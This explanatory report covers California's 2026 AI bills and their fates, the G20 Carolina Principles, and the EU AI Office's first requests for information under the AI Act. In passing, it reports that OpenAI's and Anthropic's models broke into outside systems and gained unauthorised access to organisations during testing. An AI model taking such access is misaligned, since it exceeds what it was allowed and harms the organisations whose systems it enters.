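# California's 2026 AI bills, the G20's Carolina Principles and the first EU AI Act checks

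## The three events of early September 2026

Governments make rules for artificial intelligence (AI) at several levels. In the United States, Congress has passed no general AI law, but individual states have written their own AI laws. The European Union (EU) has a single regulation, the AI Act, for all its member states. International forums such as the G20, whose members are 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, issue joint declarations, which are not law.

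On 31 August 2026, California's legislature ended its session after passing a large group of AI bills, which then went to Governor Gavin Newsom for a decision. On 1 September, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, confirmed its first compliance checks on AI companies under the AI Act. On 2 September, G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, endorsed the Carolina Principles, a US-backed text that discourages new rules where existing law is enough.

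Counts of the California AI bills range from 16 to about 30 because they use different definitions of "AI-related". The EU checks were written requests for information, not on-site audits, although some coverage presented them as inspections.

### The week in order

The European events began before September. On 2 August, the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities started enforcing the AI Act, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, which are companies that develop models able to do many different tasks and put them on the market. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is one. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*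 (2026) by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU.

The requests became public two days later, when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, described them in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). Masha Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission's statement of 1 September, which Agence France-Presse reported in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), confirmed the letters sent a week earlier.

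Reports tied the letters to a run of security incidents in July. OpenAI had acknowledged that its models broke into an outside platform for programmers during security testing. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Some of the questions concern security, and the incidents made the requests more urgent, but the incidents do not explain the timing of the letters. According to the European Commission's guidance on the Act, providers of the most advanced models had to comply from 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce those duties was already set to begin a year later.

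In Sacramento, Monday 31 August was the last day for each house to pass bills. California has a Senate and an Assembly, and both must approve the same text. If the second house amends a bill, the first house votes again on whether to concur. Legislative staff then prepare the final version, a step known as enrolling, and present it to the governor. The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2026) shows several AI bills going through two of these stages in one day. SB 1119, on children's use of companion chatbots (chatbots designed to keep up a social or emotional relationship with the user), passed the Assembly on 31 August and won the Senate's concurrence by 39 votes to 0 before the sitting closed. ("SB" marks a bill that began in the Senate, "AB" one that began in the Assembly.)

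The Senate votes divided by subject. Bills on children, advertising and health met no opposition:

- SB 867, on companion chatbots in toys, 39 to 0
- SB 903, on AI in mental health care, 40 to 0
- SB 1050, on AI-generated performers in advertisements, 40 to 0
- AB 1709, on addictive features of online platforms for under-16s, 39 to 0

Three workplace bills passed. SB 947, which restricts how employers use software to discipline or dismiss staff, passed by 28 to 10. SB 951, on notice to workers who lose their jobs to technology, passed by 29 to 10, and AB 1331, on workplace surveillance, passed by 28 to 5. The vote counts for the two Assembly bills come from the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026). Both houses sat past midnight, and their records date a few votes on other matters to 1 September.

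The AI bills reached Newsom at different times. SB 1159 arrived at 11 a.m. on 28 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), while the bills passed on the last night of the session still had to be enrolled. Jefferson Public Radio reported in *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session* that Newsom faced decisions on hundreds of bills, covering subjects from data centers to immigration enforcement.

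The G20 meeting opened in Chapel Hill the next morning. The United States holds the group's rotating presidency in 2026 and has hosted a series of ministerial meetings before a leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Washington to press G20 on light-touch AI regulation* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) named the two organisers as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The programme included Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and, by video, Elon Musk. Not all of them shared the hosts' preference for light-touch regulation. In July, after the OpenAI incident, Hassabis had called for a US body to test the most powerful systems before release.

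Before the meeting, a White House official said that Washington, as host, would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies, as Alina Maria Stan reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026). On the first day, US officials urged members to avoid creating new rules for AI, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). On the second day, the ministers released the Carolina Principles and a joint statement covering six policy areas. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) quotes Lutnick calling the outcome "a historic moment of unity".

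### A bill, a statement and a regulation

On 2 September, the California bills were not yet law, the Carolina Principles were final but would never become law, and the AI Act had been law for two years.

A California bill becomes law if the governor signs it or does nothing, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes in *California Legislation* (2026). To stop a bill, the governor has to veto it, and a two-thirds vote in both houses can override the veto. A president, by contrast, can stop a federal bill by leaving it unsigned once Congress has adjourned. The California Legislature's *2026 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2026) gives 30 September as the governor's last day to act on bills passed at the end of the session, under Article IV of the state constitution.

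New statutes ordinarily take effect on the following 1 January, but a bill may set its own date, as SB 947 does with 1 July 2027. Once in effect, a statute binds the companies it covers, including those based elsewhere that do business in California. Penalties and enforcers vary by bill. California has no single AI regulator comparable to the AI Office, and the 2026 bills did not amount to one general AI law. Amy Miller, in *California lawmakers send sweeping slate of AI bills to governor* (2026), described a package of more than 20 bills that restrict AI sector by sector.

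Ministerial statements are not binding, because ministers agree on the text by consensus and publish it without any parliament ratifying it, and no court can enforce it. The wording from Chapel Hill reflects this. The G20's *Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026) says "we aim to build our own sovereign policy frameworks informed by" the principles, and the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) says members should apply them "in a flexible manner". A government that endorsed the text could pass a strict AI law the next month without breaking any obligation, though it might have to explain itself to the other members.

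Such a text can still matter politically, because a member that dislikes a draft can hold out for changes or refuse to join. That same week, China accepted only part of a separate statement by G20 finance ministers, objecting to language on trade imbalances and debt, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026). The innovation statement met no such public objection. Lutnick said that "we had all 20 countries agree", according to the Indian news agency IANS (2026). That is the host's account, and neither text lists signatories, but the UK government's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026) also presents the text as agreed by the ministers. The statement left every member free to keep its own laws, so members gave up little by agreeing to it.

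The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of 13 June 2024) is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without national legislation. The EU has already amended it once, on 8 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out these amendments, usually known as the AI Omnibus. Among other things, they postponed the rules on high-risk systems, which are AI systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring or as safety parts of regulated products. They did not postpone the duties of general-purpose model providers.

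The AI Office can now demand documents from those providers, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The 3 percent limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The staff for this work is small compared with the industry. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

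### Who stood where

The EU is a member of the G20 in its own right, as are France, Germany and Italy. European governments therefore belong to the group that endorsed the Carolina Principles, and they are also subject to the AI Act, which their own ministers helped to adopt. This overlap means the week's events were not a simple split between America and Europe, with a deregulating G20 on one side and an enforcing Commission on the other.

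Virkkunen was in Chapel Hill that week, while the Commission's spokesman was answering questions about the requests. Axios, in *EU tech chief* (2026), reported that industry leaders criticised EU regulation in front of Virkkunen and representatives of Germany, France and Italy. Musk told the meeting that in the EU new things are "generally default illegal". Virkkunen replied in an interview that the contrast is not "so like black and white", because American courts and states often end up addressing the same concerns as the AI Act. She also wanted EU rules to become simpler and faster for business. As an EU official, she has an interest in playing down the quarrel, but the California bills are evidence for her claim that American states address the same concerns.

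The American side was also divided. The federal government hosted the G20 meeting and spoke for the United States there. California, home to much of the US technology industry, had no seat. Its legislature had passed the kind of rules the night before that federal officials were urging other countries to avoid.

### Requests for information, audits and inspections

Checks, audits and inspections are different procedures, and each puts a company in a different position, but coverage of the week used the three terms almost interchangeably.

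A *request for information* is a written demand by the AI Office for documents or answers. The company replies in writing, and officials do not visit. The August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Companies are still legally required to reply, and if one does not, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for not answering, as Euractiv explains. A request may precede a formal investigation, but it does not open one or mean that the Commission has found a breach.

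In a *third-party audit*, a body independent of the developer, not necessarily a public authority, examines an AI system or the company behind it. Among the three events, such audits feature mainly in the California bills. The law firm Wiley lists three bills that involve them in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the risks of AI systems, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, and SB 1119 requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots.

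An *on-site inspection* is a visit by officials to a company's premises to examine records, equipment or systems. The Commission carries these out under other laws. Its officials made an unannounced inspection in Ireland from 2 to 5 December 2025, in a case against the online marketplace Temu under EU rules on foreign subsidies. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports that the Commission later accused Temu's owners of failing to cooperate, partly because they had not supplied information and documents it requested. Written requests and visits can occur in the same case, which may partly explain the confusion.

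The AI Act letters involved no such visit. The news item *More than 30 AI companies were covered by the European Commission's first inspections* mistakenly calls them inspections in its title, but later quotes the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, explaining that the current stage consists of requests for information. The Commission has not named the recipients. It confirmed that it had been in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about the cybersecurity risks of their models, but would not disclose whether either was among the more than 30 companies that received a formal request.

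## How many AI bills California passed and which became law

By the 30 September deadline, Newsom had signed at least 15 of the 18 AI bills in the table below. He almost certainly vetoed two, both on health care, and one has no confirmed outcome. He also signed most of the privacy and online-safety bills that some counts include as AI legislation.

### Why the counts differ

Totals range from 16 AI bills in one account, which also lists eight privacy bills, to around 30 AI-related bills in broader tallies. VinciWorks, a compliance-training company, cites both figures in *California’s AI rulebook just got bigger. The world is watching* (2026). Miller reported "more than 20". The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, counted 26, of which 24 still awaited Newsom's decision.

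These totals largely describe the same legislation. Adding the bills group by group gives roughly the published range:

| Group | Bills added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| AI at work, in health care, in media and in chatbots; AI audits | SB 503, SB 813, SB 867, SB 903, SB 947, SB 951, SB 1000, SB 1050, SB 1111, SB 1119, AB 1331, AB 1405, AB 1609, AB 1883, AB 1979, AB 2575 | 16 |
| AI in community colleges; gene synthesis | AB 2504, AB 1864 | 18 |
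| Narrower AI laws on lawyers, college training, public meetings, university faculty and school staff | Five laws | 23 |
| Children's use of online platforms | AB 1709, AB 2246 | 25 |
| Privacy | AB 883, AB 1542, AB 2561, SB 690, SB 923 | 30 |
| Data centers | SB 886, AB 2383 | 32 |

VinciWorks names 14 of the first 16 bills. Adding SB 951 and SB 1000 makes 16, but the account that VinciWorks cites may include a different pair.

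The five narrower laws bring the total above 20 without counting any privacy bill. Three of them appear in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026): lawyers may not hand core legal work over to AI, public colleges must create AI training, and comments at local government meetings must come from real people. The other two, described in Merchant's *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (2026), protect jobs. One stops administrators from replacing California State University faculty with AI, and the other requires public school employees to be human.

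Some bills are hard to classify. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) point out in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that AB 1331, in the first group, restricts surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms even if the tools use no AI. AB 1864 requires gene synthesis companies to check their customers and the genetic material they ship, but the governor's office announced it with the AI laws. Jefferson Public Radio included the data-center bills in its account of the session, though they concern the buildings and power supply that AI depends on.

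The total could be higher still. CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law* (2026) reports that Newsom signed 13 bills on children's use of social media and AI at his first signing ceremony, and only a few of those are in the table above. Many of the bills in a count of 30 apply to employers, data brokers, advertisers or social media platforms, so the count does not mean 30 sets of duties for companies that build AI.

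### What became of each bill

"Default" in the last column means the ordinary date, 1 January 2027.

| Bill | Subject | Outcome | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Automated decisions to discipline or dismiss staff | Signed 30 September | 1 July 2027 |
| SB 951 | Notice of job losses caused by technology | Signed 30 September | Default |
| AB 1331 | Surveillance in workplace bathrooms | Signed 30 September | Default |
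| AB 1883 | Emotion recognition and neural data at work | Signed 30 September | Default |
| AB 1979 | AI in clinical work that requires a license | Signed 30 September | Default |
| SB 503 | Bias in clinical decision tools | Signed 30 September | Default |
| SB 903 | AI in mental health care | Probably vetoed | – |
| AB 2575 | Health workers' freedom to override AI | Probably vetoed | – |
| SB 1000 | Disclosures in AI-generated content | Signed 30 September | On signing |
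| SB 1050 | AI-generated performers in advertisements | Signed in September | Default |
| SB 1111 | Digital replicas of real people | Signed 30 September | Default |
| SB 1119 | Children's use of companion chatbots | Signed 10 September | Default |
| SB 867 | Companion chatbots in toys | Unconfirmed | – |
| AB 1609 | Customer-service chatbots | Signed in September | Default |
| SB 813 | Independent bodies that assess AI systems | Signed 9 September | Default |
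| AB 1405 | State registry of AI auditors | Signed 9 September | Registry due by 1 January 2029 |
| AB 1864 | Checks by gene synthesis companies | Signed 30 September | Default |
| AB 2504 | AI pilot program in community colleges | Signed by 18 September | Default |

The governor's announcement gives the dates for the last day and identifies some laws by number and others only by content. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) gives the dates for the two audit laws. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) gives 10 September for SB 1119 and the two laws on children's use of online platforms, AB 1709 and AB 2246. *Newsom Signs 2026 Budget Act and Dozens of Bills, Vetoes 24* (2026) covers the college program. In October, Frankfurt Kurnit confirmed the outcome of SB 1050 and AB 1609.

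The evidence for the two probable vetoes comes from two versions of one news story. By the afternoon of 30 September, Newsom had announced most of his decisions. *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026) reported that two health care bills, SB 903 and AB 2575, were missing from his announcement and that a decision was expected by the end of the day. The updated version, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026), reported that he had vetoed two AI bills meant to protect health care workers. These were probably SB 903 and AB 2575.

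SB 867 became law unless Newsom vetoed it.

The governor's list of laws signed on 30 September includes AB 1883, a bill on neural data by Assemblymember Isaac Bryan, listed there as being on workplace surveillance tools. Tobey and colleagues mistakenly call it "AB 1833".

AB 2564, which would have restricted companies from using personal data and AI to set a different price for each customer, appears not to have become law. CBS News' *California lawmaker pushes to ban AI-powered surveillance pricing before legislative deadline* (2026) reported in August that the bill had not yet reached the governor. Neither VinciWorks nor Frankfurt Kurnit lists it among the bills that did. Their lists are selective, so the omission is not proof, but both would probably have included a surveillance pricing ban because it would have been one of the session's most prominent measures.

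Newsom vetoed AB 1542, which would have banned businesses from selling sensitive personal information, such as location and biometric data, to third parties or sharing it with them. Consumer Reports' *California governor vetoes bill banning the sale of sensitive consumer data* describes it as an amendment to the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law. It is a privacy bill because the ban would have applied whether or not the seller or the buyer used AI. Frankfurt Kurnit followed 13 privacy, AI and digital-replica bills, and only AB 1542 failed. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues legislative update 9.27.2026* (2026) records that he signed another of the 13, AB 883, which requires data brokers to process deletion requests more often.

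### Newsom's reasons

Newsom said he vetoed AB 1542 because it was too broad, calling it a "categorical ban" and "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*. He had made similar arguments in 2024, when he vetoed a bill on frontier AI (the most capable models). He said that bill set strict standards based on model size without adequately considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

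In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, the first "No Robo Bosses Act". It would have required employers to tell workers in advance about automated decision systems, which are programs that make or help make decisions about people. HR Dive quotes his objection to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also expected rules from the state's privacy agency to address some of the same issues.

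SB 947, which Newsom signed a year later, has the same nickname but covers less. An employer must notify a worker after a decision to discipline or fire them that relied primarily on such a system, but doesn't have to give notice every time it uses one. The legislature also removed an appeals process for workers, their right to sue to make an employer comply, and all coverage of contractors, according to Lost Coast Outpost. Newsom could therefore sign SB 947 without abandoning his objections to SB 7.

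Two other subjects of 2025 vetoes also returned. *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025* (Mithani, 2025) lists SB 11, which would have extended impersonation law to deepfakes. Newsom rejected it because it required warning labels and exposed companies to significant liability. SB 1111 now applies impersonation law to some digital replicas. AB 1064 would have kept companion chatbots away from minors unless the companies had strict safeguards, and SB 1119 now regulates those chatbots for children. The argument about breadth explains less here, because SB 1119 lets children or their guardians sue for damages, as AB 1064 would have.

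At the signing ceremony for the children's bills, Newsom said that parents "can't compete with the algorithms". When he signed bills on 30 September, he said AI should "expand opportunity – not come at the expense of workers and families". With the audit laws, his office also called on the federal government to set robust national rules.

That day he also signed executive order N-10-26, which permanently declares that California will call artificial intelligence "Artificial Intelligence". His office announced it as "declaring the obvious", and his statement added that "Super intelligence is clearly not coming from the White House". WilmerHale notes that leading AI executives met President Trump in the same last days of September to endorse a federal approach based on self-regulation. The order mocked Washington, and the announcement mentions no duty for any company. His order of 21 May had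 more substance. It directed state agencies to prepare for the economic disruption that AI will bring, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026).

### How often he vetoed AI bills

Newsom vetoed a much smaller share of these bills in 2026 than in 2025. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted 16 AI and privacy bills that passed in 2025. Newsom signed 11 and vetoed five, or 31 percent. Across bills of every kind that year, he vetoed 123 of 917, or 13.4 percent, according to CalMatters.

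The nearest equivalent for 2026 is the 18 AI bills in the table of outcomes plus the seven on privacy and children's platforms. The governor vetoed three of those 25 (12 percent), including two of the 18 AI bills (11 percent). If he also vetoed SB 867, the overall share rises to 16 percent, still about half the 2025 share.

These figures are rough because each source counts a different set of bills. In *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) counted six vetoes of major technology bills in 2025. Mithani described five, two of which, on hate speech and data centers' water use, were not about AI systems. The only figure for 2024 is the veto rate for all bills, 15.7 percent, so a comparison of AI bills has to start in 2025.

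### What unions and industry won and lost

Unions had made AI a condition of their support for Newsom's expected run for president. Bloomberg Law's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026) reported in February that labor leaders from Nevada and other early-voting states wanted him to back limits on AI at work. Their list grew to nine bills, which Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the national union federation, called "a floor". Newsom signed seven of the nine, according to Johnson. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) declared victory the same day, and its president, Lorena Gonzalez, credited Newsom with "catching up" with public opinion.

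The pressure and the narrower drafting both help explain why Newsom signed a "No Robo Bosses" bill in 2026 after vetoing one in 2025, but the public record does not show which mattered more. Unions did not get everything they asked for. Gonzalez said SB 947 "should be a stronger bill", and both vetoes were of health care bills, an area where she said there was still work to do. An AFL-CIO spokesperson thought it was too soon to discuss an endorsement.

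Business groups lost the main votes but limited what the laws can cost them. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to SB 947, arguing that its definitions were too broad and would make compliance difficult. The bill became law, but without its provision letting workers sue. WilmerHale found that only one of the new laws it reviewed, SB 1119, lets private individuals sue, and that state agencies or the attorney general enforce the rest.

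The veto of AB 2575 also helped industry. The bill would have stopped developers and users of clinical AI tools from defending a lawsuit by pointing to a health worker's choice to follow or override the tool. Industry gained too when Newsom signed SB 690, which ends private lawsuits over certain kinds of website tracking and applies to some claims already in court. Frankfurt Kurnit notes, however, that people can still sue under the same act's wiretapping and eavesdropping provisions.

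The technology industry was divided over SB 813 and AB 1405. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills, saying that a separate California regime for AI audits would add to regulatory fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported them and, as Xinhua reported, urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do.

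## California's new rules for workplaces, chatbots and AI-generated media

Six of the laws Newsom signed contain the main new rules for workplaces, chatbots and AI-generated media. Two, SB 1119 and SB 1000, apply mainly to companies that build AI systems or offer them to the public. The other four apply to employers, large businesses, advertisers and other users of AI, regardless of who built the system.

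| Law | Who must comply | Who can enforce it | Penalty | Main duties start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Employers, public and private | Labor Commissioner; public prosecutors | $500 per violation | 1 July 2027 |
| SB 1119 | Operators of companion chatbots | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents | Up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one | 1 July 2027 |
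| AB 1609 | Businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Public prosecutors | Up to $5,000 for the first violation, $10,000 for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 1000 | Producers of generative AI systems open to the public in California | Attorney General; city attorneys; county counsel | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | 30 September 2026 |
| SB 1111 | Anyone who uses a digital replica to sell something or to impersonate someone | The person depicted; criminal prosecutors | At least $750 in damages, plus profits; criminal penalties for impersonation | 1 January 2027 |
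| SB 1050 | Advertisers | Those who can sue under existing advertising and competition law | Remedies under those laws | 1 January 2027 |

SB 1119 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties start six months later. SB 1000 amends the California AI Transparency Act, whose first duties began on 2 August 2026.

### Discipline and dismissal by software

SB 947 sets conditions on employers that use an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), defines such a system as any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI. The process must produce a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, that assists or replaces human judgement, and it must materially affect people. Spam filters, antivirus software, calculators and databases do not count. "Employer" includes state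 and local government, school districts and labor contractors.

Suppose that a warehouse company's software tracks how fast people work and recommends dismissing one of them. The law then applies in this order:

1. The company may not dismiss the employee on the software's recommendation alone.
2. If the company relies primarily on the recommendation, it must have a person corroborate it. The reviewer can use the data behind the recommendation or other evidence, such as a supervisor's evaluation, the personnel file, the employee's own work or interviews with witnesses.
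3. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the recommendation, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the company may not use it. The company could still dismiss the employee on other grounds.
4. When the company tells the employee of the decision, it must also provide a separate written notice in plain language. The notice has to disclose that the company relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the result. It must also give a human contact, explain the employee's right to ask about the data, and state that the company may not retaliate.
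5. The employee can then ask about the data. The company must provide "a meaningful, objective description" of the employee's own data that the software used, with other people's personal information made anonymous.

Frankfurt Kurnit summarises the last step as a right to request the data itself, but the final text provides only for a description of the data and sets no deadline for the employer to answer.

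The human review could be weak, because the reviewer may rely on the same data as the software. If a broken scanner made the warehouse employee look slow, a reviewer who checked only the scanner's records could confirm the mistake.

These duties also depend on the word "primarily", which the law does not define. An employer that treats the recommendation as one factor among several owes the employee neither the review nor the notice. The law partly offsets this by shifting the burden of proof in cases about the review duties. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Employers therefore have a reason to keep records of how they reached each decision.

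Other prohibitions apply no matter how much the employer relies on the software. An employer may not use an automated system to infer an employee's protected status, such as race, religion or disability. It also may not use one to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then act against them for it.

The Labor Commissioner, who enforces California's wage and workplace laws, can investigate complaints, issue citations and sue. The commissioner and public prosecutors can also ask a court for an injunction, punitive damages and legal fees. The $500 penalty is small for a large employer. If each missing notice counts as one violation, a company that dismissed 100 people without the required notice would owe $50,000. SB 947 does not give employees the right to sue, so its effect will depend heavily on how many cases public officials take up.

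A union contract can waive the law only if it does so explicitly and also protects workers from "algorithmic management". The law also exempts systems employers need in order to comply with federal law or contracts on aircraft development, defense and space. Cities and counties may set stricter rules. An employer that gives notice under SB 947 does not have to give a similar notice under other state laws. However, businesses subject to California's main privacy law must still follow the state privacy agency's rules on automated decisions.

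### What changed after the veto of SB 7

SB 7, the 2025 bill, covered hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, according to HR Dive. The new law, SB 947, requires review and notice only for discipline and dismissal, not when an employer uses software to choose whom to hire or promote.

SB 7 would have required the employer or its vendor to give the advance notice in writing, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 7 (McNerney)*. The duty would have applied whenever a system could affect working conditions, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote both bills, left advance notice out of SB 947.

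In his veto message, Newsom also said that SB 7's restrictions could take away "a potentially valuable tool for rewarding high-performing employees", and that the bill failed to address misuse directly. SB 947 addresses the first complaint by not regulating promotions. It partly addresses the second because its main rules apply to one specific practice, punishing or dismissing someone based on a computer's output.

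SB 947 itself became narrower during 2026. Besides the loss of workers' right to sue, the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show three changes:

- At first, an employer owed notice if software merely assisted in a decision. Later versions required notice only if the employer relied primarily on the software.
- A right to a copy of the last 12 months of data became a right to a description.
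- The main duties stopped covering "deactivation", which is when a platform shuts off a gig worker's account, and the text replaced most references to "workers" with "employees".

The last change mattered most to Uber and Lyft, which had heavily opposed the protections for gig workers, according to Maxwell. The clause on the burden of proof still mentions deactivation, although the duties it enforces no longer do.

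The California Chamber of Commerce reasonably called the definitions too broad, since a score from any "data analytics" tool can qualify, including scores from a lot of ordinary business software. But the objection is weaker against the final text, because the costly duties apply only when an employer relies primarily on such a tool to punish or dismiss someone.

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 947* (2026). Supporters replied that the consequences of an error are too serious to leave to software. McNerney had said in 2025 that hundreds of "bossware" products were on sale and that some had led to accidental dismissals. In 2026 he said that "no worker should ever be fired or disciplined by a machine". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026)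 acknowledged that such systems can find hidden patterns in huge datasets faster than people can, but warned that relying on them for life-changing decisions without proper oversight can be dangerous.

### Other laws on work and the professions

Newsom signed three more laws on employers the same day, which Wiley summarises in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. AB 1883 places restrictions on using AI surveillance tools to recognise a worker's emotional state or to collect neural data (measurements of brain or nervous system activity). AB 1331 prohibits surveillance in workplace bathrooms, among other practices.

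When a mass layoff, relocation or termination results substantially from AI or other automated technology, SB 951 requires the employer to add specified information to the notice that state law already requires. The law also sets up related reporting to the state. The original bill would have required 90 days' notice of layoffs caused by AI, instead of the usual 60, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026). Wiley's summary of the bill that passed mentions the added information but not a longer notice period.

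AB 1979, one of the new laws, prohibits certain health facilities and medical offices from using AI to perform, on its own, a clinical function reserved by law for a licensed professional. AI may still assist with clinical decisions. According to Maxwell, AB 1979 also extends medical confidentiality to health chatbots. The California Nurses Association welcomed the law, and its president, Sandy Reding, said that AI "must support, not replace" the judgement of nurses and other clinicians.

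SB 503 requires developers and users of clinical decision tools to make reasonable efforts to identify systems with known or reasonably foreseeable risks of biased results. SB 574 requires lawyers who use generative AI to protect confidential information, verify what the AI produces, correct invented material and check every citation in a court filing.

### Companion chatbots and children

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, dates from 2025. It requires operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. According to Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, operators must also tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, remind them of this every three hours while encouraging a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content.

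The same year, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots. He thought its prohibitions might amount to a total ban on children using conversational chatbots, and he promised to work with legislators to build on SB 243 in 2026, according to DLA Piper (2025). SB 1119, which followed, lets children use companion chatbots but regulates the product they get.

SB 243's knowledge test gave operators little reason to find out a user's age, because an operator that did not know it had no special duties towards that user. SB 1119, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), gives operators two options. They can determine each user's age, mainly through the age information that operating systems and app stores must supply under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, or they can apply the child protections to everyone.

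The second option would be unattractive for many companies, because adults would also get the settings designed for children. By default, a child's chatbot:

- keeps no lasting memory of earlier conversations;
- sends no push notifications;
- limits a single session to one hour;
- limits total use of the operator's companion chatbots to two hours a day.

Only a parent can change these settings, which stay in place if the child's account is not linked to a parent's. Parents must also be able to turn off access completely for a child under 16. Users aged 16 and 17 may return to stored conversations, as long as the operator does not use those conversations to build a lasting profile. An operator that applies the rules to everyone may change the settings only for someone it actually knows to be an adult.

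The law also requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot output or conduct towards children. The chatbot should not claim to be human, conscious or capable of emotion. It should not express or simulate romantic interest, claim a special understanding of the child, encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support, or use excessive flattery. The list also includes encouraging self-harm, discouraging breaks, and asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going.

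The rules on chatbot romance and chatbots claiming to be human protect only users under 18, unless the operator has chosen to treat everyone as a child. Frankfurt Kurnit's description of them as prohibitions on chatbots generally is therefore too broad. An operator that took reasonable measures has not broken the law merely because one prohibited reply got through. For adults, the older rule still requires the operator to disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled.

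Operators also need a crisis protocol. If a child expresses suicidal thoughts, the service must provide a timely referral to a hotline or similar help. If the operator judges that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's, connect the child directly to a crisis line, or do both. Alerting the parent is not an option if the alert could itself put the child at risk of serious harm. If the operator alerts a parent, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years.

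Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must assess the risks to children and take steps to reduce them. The risks include physical and financial harm, severe emotional harm, serious intrusions on privacy and illegal discrimination. Operators may not sell children's personal information or use the contents of a child's chats to build an advertising profile. They may show clearly labelled advertisements related to the current session. Larger operators must also pay for independent audits. The first is due by 1 January 2029 for chatbots already on the market, but operators with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt until 2032.

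A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue only over certain parts of the law, including the crisis protocol, the default settings and the list of 14 prohibited outputs. They cannot sue over the risk assessment, the advertising rules or the audits. A claim for financial harm must exceed $1,000, and a claim for emotional harm must involve serious distress.

CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) shows that earlier versions were tougher. They would have given operators a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors. They also offered punitive damages to families who sued, and required auditors to send their full reports to the Attorney General. Under the final law, the operator submits a summary, and the Attorney General can obtain the full report only for cause. Without the general duty, a family has to connect the harm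 to one of the specific rules, which could make it harder to sue over a danger the legislature did not foresee.

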